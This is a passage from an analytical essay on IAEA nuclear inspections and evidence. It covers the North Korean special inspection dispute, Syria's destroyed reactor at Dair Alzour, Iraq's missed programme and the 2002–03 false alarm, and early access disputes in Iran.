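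A mismatch was also weak evidence at first. Blix told the Council that errors in states' reports are common and that closer investigation usually clears them up. This mismatch remained after months of questions, but the IAEA still could not tell whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. A few grams might come from an undeclared experiment, whereas the IAEA defines 8 kg as a "significant quantity".

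The waste could settle this, because samples would show which fuel it came from and its volume would indicate how much plutonium North Korea had extracted. It is also very hard to move or hide. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but Blix estimated that separating one kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of radioactive waste. At that rate, 8 kg of plutonium would leave some 1,600 cubic metres.

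### From an informal visit to a refused inspection

Information from another state had drawn the IAEA's attention to possible waste sites at Yongbyon. North Korea's atomic energy minister had earlier invited agency officials to see sites whether or not the initial report listed them, and the officials made two short visits in September 1992. The site they saw on 11 September turned out to be unrelated to nuclear work, and the IAEA stopped pursuing it. On 14 September they saw a building under military control that appeared to have one storey and contained military equipment.

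Satellite pictures taken during the building's construction later revealed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Pictures taken that autumn showed a second site being covered with earth. Someone had removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. The site's layout closely resembled that of a nuclear waste store at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, that inspectors already knew.

Blix first tried to gain access without invoking the special inspection articles. At a meeting in Vienna from 30 November to 1 December 1992, he asked the minister, Choi Hak Gun, to honour the earlier invitation and let officials return and take samples. The IAEA thought an informal visit would be "more acceptable" to North Korea and less dramatic. Choi's side replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal"; it did not refuse outright, but gave no permission. In January 1993 the IAEA announced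 that it needed information under articles 73 and 77, sent a senior team to Pyongyang, and had its regular inspectors discuss the discrepancies there for almost two weeks. On 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites.

The Board met from 22 to 25 February. In closed session, the Secretariat explained the discrepancies and showed the governors the satellite pictures. The Board then resolved, without a vote, that access was "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report again within a month. On 10 March North Korea replied that it could not consider receiving inspectors during Team Spirit, an American and South Korean military exercise. Two days later it gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty. The Board confirmed on 18 March that the safeguards agreement remained in force in the meantime. On 30 March Choi offered consultations but again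 ruled out any discussion of a special inspection.

On 1 April 1993, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. It also found, under article 19, that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion, and reported both findings to the Security Council. The vote was 28 to 2, with China and Libya against. The Board could act so quickly because it relied on the refusal of access and did not have to establish that any plutonium was missing. The dispute had started over that question, which remained unresolved.

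North Korea had reasons for refusing that an innocent state might also have given. It was technically still at war, the sites were military, and its withdrawal statement predicted that the United States would "demand the opening of one military site today and another tomorrow". A needless inspection would harm a state in that position far more than an ordinary state, which would lose only a few working days. Blix answered that military equipment in a building doesn't exempt it from inspection, and he offered arrangements to protect military secrets as long as inspectors could take samples. The offer removed much of an innocent state's motive to refuse, so the refusal became stronger evidence of guilt.

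### What the finding achieved

The Security Council first responded with resolution 825, adopted on 11 May 1993, which called on North Korea to comply and asked Blix to keep consulting, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, the day before it would have taken effect. The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), which contains Blix's report of that September, describes months of telexes about who should consult whom. Inspectors who came in August could do only part of their work, and talks in Pyongyang at the start of September made no progress on the main dispute.

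North Korea then destroyed another source of evidence. It claimed that its 5-megawatt reactor still held the first load of fuel. Measurements on selected rods could have shown whether North Korea had secretly replaced that load, which would have let it reprocess the old fuel for plutonium. In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor hastily, in a way that made the measurements impossible. The IAEA suspended non-medical technical assistance to North Korea on 10 June, and North Korea gave up its IAEA membership three days later.

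That October, North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant, and the United States would arrange to supply two large power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. The IAEA monitored the freeze, but North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main questions. In 2000 the Secretariat estimated that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's initial report, but North Korea would not discuss the work.

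The arrangement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the treaty the next month. It tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than 14 years after the first inconsistencies. The IAEA never entered the lower storey of the military building, sampled the buried site or verified the initial report.

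Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, argues that the 1994 arrangements are no model for a new freeze because they did not specifically address undeclared enrichment or reprocessing plants. The criticism is fair, but the freeze did stop plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. The United States agreed to wait for an answer about the plutonium North Korea had already produced, possibly only a small amount, in return for a halt to much larger production. A government mainly concerned with preventing bombs could reasonably make that trade, even though it left the IAEA's demand unmet.

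### Intelligence supplied by states

The demand for a special inspection is the best-known precedent from the North Korean case, but a former official interviewed in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* considers another much more important. He points out that the Secretariat already had the authority to request the inspection and went to the Board for political support. At that meeting, it presented third-party information for the first time. The Board had previously maintained that the Secretariat should not use information that only some states could provide. Afterwards, such information became a routine part of safeguards.

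The IAEA's Statute already invited members to supply information they thought helpful. The old restriction had protected states from one another, since only a few had spy satellites and those few could choose whom to expose. It also left inspectors poorly equipped to find undeclared sites. In 1992 no commercial satellite images were good enough to replace those of the intelligence agencies.

North Korea objected that the United States had "fabricated" the information. Blix replied that the doubts about the initial report came from the IAEA's own analyses and from North Korea's own data. Having established that some waste was missing, inspectors could not ignore pictures of what looked like a waste store. They also checked the information by comparing pictures taken at different times, comparing them with a known site in Iraq, and asking to visit. Their September visits showed why going to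 look matters, because one of the two suspected places was a false alarm.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the order of the evidence matters. Suppose the odds of undeclared plutonium were 1 to 10 before anyone took a sample, and a lasting mismatch is ten times as likely if plutonium is missing as if it is not. The mismatch alone raises the probability to 50%. If the satellite pictures are five times as likely when there is a hidden waste site, they raise it to 83%. If a hostile supplier would have produced such pictures either way, they add no evidence and the probability stays at 50%. That is still far above any reasonable threshold for an inspection, so the request to North Korea could be justified even to someone who completely distrusted the United States, while a request based only on supplied intelligence could not.

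A government that supplies intelligence can also manipulate an inspectorate without forging anything, by giving it accurate information about an enemy and none about an ally. North Korea made this complaint too when it accused the IAEA of applying "dual criteria" and tolerating nuclear ambitions in Japan and South Korea. Inspectors can check the images they receive but not whether a government has withheld others. They can reduce the problem by buying commercial images and choosing where to look, which became much easier after the 1990s. A supplier may also forbid the IAEA to show its evidence to the accused state, which became a serious problem in Iran.

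A government can also choose when to hand over its information, and in the Syrian case the IAEA received it too late to see the building intact.

### The building at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until March 2018 (IAEA 2025). Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. In April 2008 the United States gave the IAEA photographs and other information indicating that the destroyed building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help since about 2001. ElBaradei, still Director General, publicly deplored both the bombing and the delay in telling the agency. Before the attack, inspectors could have asked to see the building, and its purpose would have been obvious from the inside.

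Syria allowed one visit, in June 2008. Samples from the visit contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, although Syria had declared no such material at the site. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, but the IAEA considered this unlikely because the particles had the wrong composition for munitions. According to The Jerusalem Post, the government maintained that the site was a conventional military base. It refused a return visit and access to three other locations possibly connected to the reactor. After the IAEA asked to see those locations, satellite images showed landscaping there and the removal of large containers. Images of Yongbyon had similarly shown a waste site being covered with earth.

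The IAEA kept asking for almost three years without demanding a special inspection. Meanwhile, it examined the size and layout of the destroyed building and the capacity of the water pumps at the site, all of which were consistent with a reactor. In May 2011 the Director General concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024) restates that assessment. On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted for the resolution, while six, including Russia and China, voted against it and 11 abstained.

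The Syrian finding was harder to support with evidence than the North Korean one. In 1993 the governors only had to agree that North Korea had refused an inspection the Board had declared essential, whereas in 2011 they had to accept a technical judgement about a building that no longer existed. The majority still accepted "very likely" as sufficient, which shows that the Board can make a formal finding without certainty.

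New evidence came late and depended on politics. In 2024, still under Bashar al-Assad, Syria let the IAEA take samples at the three related locations. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that they contained uranium from human activity. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (Kroepke, 2025) reports that the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed in June 2025 to unrestricted access to four locations. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that in July 2026 his government told the IAEA it had found undeclared nuclear material. Israel apparently already knew of the material. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had spent two years closely monitoring a place called Site 99, where Israeli officials said Assad's government had stored material from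 the reactor project.

In August 2026 Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, went to Syria with a team of inspectors. They watched the excavation of the reactor's remains at Dair Alzour, and at an undeclared site they watched workers unearth 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. They also inspected sites for making and storing fuel and for planned reprocessing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). The metal amounts to about seven significant quantities, at 75 kg of uranium-235 each, but making a bomb from it would require a reactor or an enrichment plant.

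News agencies that saw the IAEA's confidential report describe its conclusion differently. *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the IAEA was "able to establish" that Syria had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel plant and a fuel store. The Straits Times' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* reports only that the IAEA confirmed the reactor as "very likely", with fuel made in Syria. Grossi left little doubt on 7 September, when he told the press that the reactor's configuration was "very efficient" at producing material for weapons (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

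On 9 September 2026 the Board unanimously ended the 2011 finding, but the British statement to the Board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), noted that the origin of the nuclear material remained unexplained. *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*, an opinion article in The Algemeiner, raises the question of whether North Korea also helped Syria with plutonium separation.

| | North Korea | Syria |
|---|---|---|
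| Start of activity | Undeclared plutonium separation, before May 1992 | Reactor construction, about 2001 by the American estimate |
| First warning | July 1992, from samples | September 2007, from the bombing; April 2008, from American information to the IAEA |
| Request for access | By September 1992, informally; 9 February 1993, as a special inspection | 2008; never as a special inspection |
| Access | September 1992, upper storey of one building; none to the lower storey or the buried site | June 2008, one visit; August 2026, full access |
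| Non-compliance finding | 1 April 1993 | 9 June 2011; ended 9 September 2026 |
| Enforcement | Security Council call to comply, 11 May 1993; sanctions only after the test of October 2006 | None |

The proof lag was about nine months in North Korea. In Syria it was more than three years, even counting only from April 2008, when the United States gave the IAEA its information.

### Should the IAEA have demanded a special inspection in Syria?

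The legal condition for a special inspection in Syria was easy to meet. After June 2008 the IAEA had uranium particles without a convincing explanation, a levelled site and a government that would not let inspectors return, so it could hardly claim that its information was adequate. It still had discretion over whether to request the inspection.

Those who preferred to keep talking could cite the risk that Syria would refuse a special inspection. North Korea had answered the only earlier demand for one with a notice of withdrawal, and for the next year and a half inspectors could do little there beyond maintaining seals and cameras. Syria might have responded the same way and closed its one declared research reactor, near Damascus, to inspectors. As long as the IAEA requested access without demanding it, Assad's government could still change its mind without losing face, and in 2024 it did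 admit inspectors to the related locations.

This argument was much stronger in North Korea than in Syria. North Korea had a working reactor, a reprocessing plant and fuel that could yield plutonium, and inspectors lost sight of important evidence when relations broke down. Syria's declared activities were tiny, and it was already refusing access to every place that mattered. The polite approach also took sixteen years to yield samples from the related locations. The North Korean case suggests that a demand in Syria would have brought a faster finding but no access. If the Board had moved as quickly as in 1993, a request in November 2008 would have led to a finding in January 2009, two and a half years earlier than the actual one.

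The Board might not have moved as quickly on Syria as it had on North Korea. In February and March 1993 it supported Blix without a vote, and only two members opposed its April finding. The Syrian case divided the Board because many governments were at least as angry about Israel's attack as about the building. In September 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna still demanded, in its *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), that the attacker be held accountable, as Iran had done for more than a decade. If the Director General had asked for a special inspection and failed to win the Board's support, every other suspected state would have seen that it could refuse one without consequences.

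The request carried political risk, but the Secretariat could make it without a vote, and a refusal might have made a later Board vote easier to win. Governors who doubted American intelligence, or who did not want to endorse a bombing, could still have agreed that a state must admit inspectors. To support the 2011 resolution, they instead had to agree that Syria had built a reactor. With a divided Board, the Secretariat had good reason to copy the North Korean procedure, which separated the duty to give access from the question of guilt.

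The destruction of the site reduced the likely benefit of an inspection. Israel had demolished the reactor and Syria had removed the rubble, so inspectors might have found nothing, and Syria would have presented that as proof of innocence. The danger was also less urgent than in North Korea, because a bombed reactor produces no plutonium. Under the decision rule, both the probability of detection and the loss an inspection could prevent seemed low.

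Later discoveries weaken both points. One short visit in 2008 was enough to find uranium particles, and almost 19 years after the attack, diggers at Dair Alzour uncovered infrastructure that the IAEA called "consistent with a nuclear reactor" (quoted in Zappei 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). A special inspection could also have covered the related locations, which Israel had not bombed. Waiting also put the fuel at risk, because 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium metal remained outside the IAEA's control through 13 years of civil war. North Korea's hurried unloading of its reactor in 1994 shows that evidence tends to get worse with time, so the fear that Syria was destroying evidence was a reason to request an inspection sooner.

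PNNL's former inspector recalls that before 1993 nobody used the IAEA's power to request special inspections, because a request would mark a state as a suspect. Disuse makes this problem worse, because if the agency demands a special inspection only once in 15 years, every demand looks like an accusation and an innocent state has more reason to resist. Requests would carry much less stigma if the agency regularly used them to clear up poor records and minor discrepancies.

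On balance, the case for demanding a special inspection in Syria was stronger than the case against it. Syria would most likely have refused, but the IAEA would have lost little of the access it still had, and the Board would have had a clear violation to judge by early 2009. Defenders of the IAEA's restraint can reasonably argue that a second defiance would have done more harm than making no demand, especially with Russia and China likely to block sanctions. Unpunished defiance does weaken the power to demand inspections, and North Korea faced few consequences for its refusal in 1993 and obtained the promise of two power reactors the following year. But making no demand had a similar effect, since Syria refused access for years without ever facing one.

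## Iraq: a programme missed before 1991 and a false alarm in 2002–2003

During the 1980s Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme, and neither the IAEA nor any intelligence agency grasped its size until after the Gulf War of 1991. In 2002 the American and British governments suspected that Iraq had revived the programme, and in March 2003 they invaded. Iraq had not revived it, and inspectors had found no sign that it had. The first mistake contributed to the second, because analysts who had missed a real programme were determined not to miss another.

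### What routine inspections could not see

Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of an American presidential inquiry, Iraq formally began to pursue uranium enrichment soon after its war with Iran started in 1980. It tried several methods, including electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets bend a beam of uranium ions and the lighter uranium-235 bends more sharply than the rest. It also tried gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, and had built four by 1990.

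The accounts at Tuwaitha showed nothing wrong because the enrichment programme had its own supply of uranium, which was never recorded in them. A material balance can reveal only the loss of recorded material. By the mid-1980s Iraq was extracting enough ore for the programme from its phosphate mines, according to the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a British inquiry by a Committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Butler. The IAEA later concluded that Iraq had used this ore to make industrial quantities of feed material for electromagnetic separation, according to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group.

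Much of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in undeclared buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004) blames the assumption, shared by governments at the time, that a state that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty would keep its word, so the IAEA only had to verify what the state declared. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, believes the agency could have learned much more about Iraq's intentions from the "quite numerous" open sources of the late 1980s and from information held by other states. But nobody at the IAEA was putting such information together. The agency could have requested a special inspection, but it had no specific suspicion to base one on.

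The intelligence agencies did little better. In November 1990 American analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. This reassured them even though nobody had searched the places where the evidence was.

### The discoveries of 1991

Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991, which set the ceasefire terms, gave inspectors access to any site, person or document in Iraq. The first IAEA team arrived on 15 May. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq had already stripped the separation equipment from the Tuwaitha and Tarmiya sites.

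Overhead photographs helped the inspectors work out what was missing. In an interview with PNNL, a former inspector remembers an expert sorting pictures of Tarmiya's buildings into two piles. The expert explained that the large halls were for enrichment up to 5% and the smaller ones for higher levels, as at Oak Ridge, the American enrichment site. In June Iraqi officials denied the second team access to sites, but inspectors later found the huge magnet poles pictured in the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme in July, and on 18 July, nine weeks after the first inspection, the IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance.

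The admission was incomplete. Iraq concealed parts of its centrifuge and weapon-design work until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected. It had also secretly destroyed equipment and documents in the summer of 1991, which Baute considers its most damaging act of concealment. The destruction removed evidence of the weapons work and much of the evidence that could later have shown that Iraq had stopped it. Inspectors later had to dig in the desert to establish what had existed.

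After these discoveries, the IAEA began routinely analysing particles swiped from surfaces, started to study open sources, procurement and satellite images, and gained wider rights under the Additional Protocol. Baute maintains that with such rights inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for buildings on a site they already visited, but less so for a place like Tarmiya, which someone would first have had to notice.

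Better information also produced false alarms. The UN commission responsible for Iraq's other weapons passed on reports of an underground plutonium reactor in Salah al-Din province. The IAEA's tenth team searched the site in detail and found no such facility. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that past underestimates of Iraq, such as the programme missed in the 1980s, affected later British assessments more than past overestimates did, though both deserved equal attention.

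### The access of 2002

By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all weapons-usable material from Iraq and nearly finished destroying the programme's equipment. Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In December 2000 American agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild its programme. In October 2002 most of them concluded, with "moderate confidence", that Iraq was rebuilding it and could have a weapon within the decade, though probably not before 2007.

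On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441. The Council found Iraq already in material breach of its obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply, and demanded a full declaration of its weapons programmes within 30 days. Inspectors could go anywhere, including presidential palaces, without notice, and could interview Iraqis in private or abroad. False statements in the declaration, combined with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a further material breach.

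The inspectors returned on 27 November. By 7 March 2003, 100 days later, the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, 21 of which it had not inspected before. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, was looking for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. By the end of February it had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice, according to a UN summary on the news site Scoop (2003).

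IAEA teams also took weekly air samples and drove radiation detectors about 2,000 km in three weeks, past barracks, factories and houses. Interviews went less well because Iraqi scientists at first insisted on recording them and keeping the tapes. The IAEA held its first two unrecorded private interviews only in the last days before its March report.

### The aluminium tubes

The case for a revived programme rested mainly on aluminium tubes. In March 2001 intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength alloy, and American agencies obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. Iraq wanted over 100,000 of them, according to Albright (2003), a physicist and former inspector. The CIA believed the tubes were rotors, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges. The US Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more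 likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

Every agency agreed that the tubes could serve as centrifuge rotors, but they would have been poor ones. After tests at Oak Ridge, government experts calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The tubes also had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq would have placed much the same order if it had only wanted rockets, so the order was weak evidence that it wanted centrifuges.

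The CIA's main reply was that Iraq had demanded tubes made more precisely than a rocket needs. A CIA officer suggested checking this by getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. In early September 2002 the agency rejected the request as unnecessary because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

Inspectors tested the rocket explanation in Iraq. The IAEA assembled a team of centrifuge specialists, interviewed the people involved, and obtained design documents, purchase records, samples and committee minutes. The specifications turned out to have a mundane origin. Before 1987, Iraqi engineers had measured a few imported rockets and built copies from the measurements. The copies performed badly, and each committee that tried to fix the project changed the specifications again.

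On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that the tubes were "not likely" to have been for centrifuges and that it was highly unlikely Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. Inspectors had reached this conclusion in at most 100 days, while the American agencies had been arguing about the tubes for two years.

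### The uranium from Niger

The other warning came from a foreign intelligence service, which gave the CIA three reports in late 2001 and early 2002. One contained the purported text of a July 2000 agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium concentrate. The contacts behind the story included a visit to Niger in February 1999 by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican. Iraqi officials later maintained that he had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad.

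In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of documents about the supposed sale. State Department analysts soon doubted that they were genuine, but the CIA did not examine them for months. The United States passed copies to the IAEA in early February 2003. Inspectors compared them with authentic letters from Niger's government and quickly recognised them as forgeries. The signatures and letterheads were wrong, the agreement cited an outdated law, and a meeting was dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday.

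On 7 March, about a month after receiving the documents, ElBaradei told the Council that they were not authentic and that the specific allegations were unfounded. The CIA withdrew its three reports in April, after the invasion.

The forgery did not rule out Iraqi interest in African uranium. British analysts had inferred this interest from the 1999 visit, because uranium ore made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. A former prime minister of Niger also recalled that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. He had let the subject drop. Even if he understood the Iraqis correctly, his account was evidence of a possible inquiry, not a purchase.

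### How much a negative inspection should count

ElBaradei concluded on 7 March that three months of intrusive inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. In mid-March the American government advised him to withdraw his inspectors (his statement is in United Nations, 2003). On 19 March, the day before the invasion began, Blix still presented a plan for further inspections (recorded in the Acronym Institute's *A Peaceful Path to Disarmament?*, 2003).

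The negative results changed few minds in Washington and London because many officials attributed them to Iraqi deception. American army analysts dismissed the rocket story as "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA took a similar view. The *Executive Summary* (2016) of the Iraq Inquiry, a second and longer British investigation, found that officials treated Iraq's denials as further evidence of a strategy of denial. On 18 March the prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament that it was "palpably absurd" to claim that Saddam had destroyed his weapons on his own initiative.

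The decision rule's arithmetic shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Let p be the probability of a secret programme before the inspections and d the chance that inspectors would find it if it existed. Assume for simplicity that they never find a programme where there is none. After a negative result, the probability is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Chance of finding a real programme (d) | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% | Starting from 95% |
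|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 30% | 41% | 74% | 93% |
| 80% | 17% | 44% | 79% |
| 95% | 5% | 17% | 49% |

If Iraq could hide anything from inspectors, d is zero and a negative result leaves the probability of a programme unchanged. A negative result could raise that probability only if inspectors were more likely to find nothing when Iraq had a programme than when it didn't, which isn't true for any value of d. Even someone who believes in perfect concealment therefore can't count the inspections as evidence of a programme.

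The value of d was probably high for an enrichment plant. A plant that could supply a bomb needs thousands of centrifuges, power, specialised parts and trained staff, and inspectors had visited the new and rebuilt structures that satellite images had revealed. They also found that Iraqi industry had decayed badly since the 1980s. For a few scientists doing calculations in an office, or for a small stock of chemical or biological weapons, d was much lower. The negative results were therefore much stronger evidence against a bomb programme than against nerve gas, a difference that politicians obscured when they spoke of "weapons of mass destruction" as a single category.

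The inspectors had not only found no programme but had also discredited the two main warnings. The American agencies should then have removed whatever those warnings had added to their estimate of the probability that Iraq had a programme. That would have returned them roughly to their position of December 2000, before they had heard of the tubes, and the empty sites should have lowered their estimate further.

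The Committee of Privy Counsellors was surprised that neither policy-makers nor the intelligence community re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003 as the negative results accumulated. The Iraq Inquiry thought a formal reassessment should have followed Blix's report of 14 February or, at the latest, his report of 7 March.

There was also a legal reason why negative results could not stop enforcement. The British Attorney General advised that the test was how far Iraq had complied and cooperated with resolution 1441. Under such a test, a state with no weapons can still be in breach. British officials had thought about triggers in similar terms in March 2002, when they advised on what might lead the Council to support force but did not list the case in which inspectors were admitted and found nothing. The triggers they listed were incontrovertible proof of large-scale activity, Iraq's refusal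 to admit inspectors, and the admission of inspectors who then either found enough evidence or were expelled.

### What investigators found after the war

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country from May 2003 to September 2004, as its last head, Charles Duelfer, recounts in *Finding the Truth*. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, that its ability to restart one had steadily declined, and that the aluminium tubes it had tried to import were for rockets. Iraq had kept trying to import precise tubes while accepting lower-quality local ones for its rockets, which suggested another use. The group attributed this to bureaucracy and fear, because engineers had tightened the specifications partly to appear to be solving the rockets' problems. It found only one offer of uranium to Iraq since 1991, from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, which Iraq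 had apparently turned down.

The WMD Commission blamed poor analysis and found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts. One of its own interviews makes the finding about pressure hard to accept in full. The Department of Energy had rejected the aluminium tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of the Niger reports. Its analyst told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

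| | Programme before 1991 | Alleged revival |
|---|---|---|
| Start of activity | Early 1980s | None |
| First warning | Late 1980s, in scattered open sources; 1991, from defectors and images | March 2001, tubes; late 2001, Niger |
| Request for access | April 1991, by resolution 687 | 8 November 2002, by resolution 1441 |
| Access | From 15 May 1991, with obstruction | From 27 November 2002 |
| Formal finding | 18 July 1991, non-compliance | None of a revived programme; "no evidence" reported 7 March 2003 |
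| Enforcement | Destruction and removal of equipment and material, 1991–1994 | Invasion, 20 March 2003 |

### Did past deception justify the suspicion?

Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme for a decade and lied to inspectors for years after his defeat. Defenders of the two governments argue that, given this record, anyone would have started by thinking Iraq was very likely guilty, and the WMD Commission agrees that the suspicion was reasonable. Blix has written that his "gut feelings" were that Iraq still had prohibited items. Iraq's cooperation was also late and partial, and ElBaradei thought its improvement in early 2003 was possibly a response to growing pressure. In addition, an army on the border could not wait for years while inspectors finished.

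A high prior does matter. As the table shows, someone who began at 95% and trusted inspectors to find 80% of real programmes would still have been at 79% after a negative result. But the American agencies had claimed only moderate confidence in a nuclear revival, which is well below 95%. People who make this argument also tend to count Iraq's past twice, first to set a high starting probability and then to explain away each negative result. Iraq's record was a good reason to assume that it would hide things well, and so to choose a lower d. But d had to be estimated separately for each kind of weapon, and for large enrichment plants it couldn't reasonably be close to zero.

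Iraq's incomplete cooperation was weaker evidence of hidden weapons programmes than it seemed, because Iraq would have cooperated badly even without them. Its officials feared their superiors, it had destroyed many of its own records, and only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew of some of his decisions to end the programmes. The strongest argument for the invasion is that pressure on Iraq could not last, but this is a better argument for setting a deadline for access and interviews. The Americans themselves estimated that Iraq was probably at least four years from a bomb, and it could not have got much closer in a few more months with inspectors in its factories. Iraq's record justified demanding the 2002 inspections, but it did not justify ignoring their nuclear findings.

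## Iran: two decades of access disputes

Inspectors in Iraq had almost unlimited access in 2002 and found no nuclear programme. In Iran they have found traces of undeclared nuclear work several times, usually after waiting a long time to enter sites that Iran was already cleaning up. The disputes led the IAEA's board to find Iran non-compliant in 2005 and 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the second finding, and the IAEA has since lost track of a stock of near-weapons-grade uranium.

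### Natanz and the Kalaye workshop

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told the press about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The Congressional Research Service describes exile groups' record of accuracy as mixed, so this was a weak warning from a hostile source, but following it up took little effort. In September ElBaradei asked Iran's vice-president, Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, whether Iran was building a large underground facility at Natanz, and Aghazadeh agreed to a visit. ElBaradei went in February 2003 and learned that a pilot enrichment plant was nearly complete and a much larger one was under construction.

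Building the plants in secret was not in itself a violation, because the rules that then applied to Iran required a state to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium would have been a violation, and Iran denied having done so. In June, the IAEA (2003) reported Iran's claim that it had developed its centrifuges entirely through simulations.

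The obvious place to check was the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where Iran admitted making centrifuge parts. States do not have to declare a parts workshop as a nuclear facility, so the IAEA could only appeal to Iran's professed policy of transparency. On 5 May 2003 ElBaradei repeated the request to take samples there, but Iran did not agree until inspectors came on 9–12 August. By then Iran had made "considerable modifications" to the building, and the IAEA's Board worried that these would distort the results. The samples nevertheless contained particles of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with small amounts of uranium gas.

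Samples from Natanz contained highly enriched uranium, which RFE/RL (2003) described as weapons-grade. Iran said it had bought contaminated parts abroad, which contradicted its earlier claim that the programme was entirely home-grown. Iran had also claimed that the programme began in 1997, but the Arms Control Association noted that Iran now gave the date as 1985. The IAEA later concluded that its evidence tended to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles. The samples had therefore raised a false alarm about bomb-grade enrichment in Iran, but they helped to expose false declarations.

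The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005, 37 months after the exiles' press conference. Before then, Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and in December 2003 Iran began to apply an Additional Protocol voluntarily. The Board acted after Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005, and it referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran stopped applying the protocol the same month. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006 and extended them several times up to 2010.

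### What environmental samples can show

At Kalaye the inspectors relied on environmental sampling, which involves wiping floors, walls and equipment with cotton cloths, or collecting soil. Laboratories then search the samples for microscopic particles of uranium. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a mass spectrometer to measure the isotope proportions. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235. A higher share means that someone has enriched the material, and a lower share means that it is depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment. Uranium-236 forms in reactors and is almost absent from nature, so its presence shows that some of the uranium was once reactor fuel. Even particles with the natural isotope mix can have a chemical form that only industrial processing produces.

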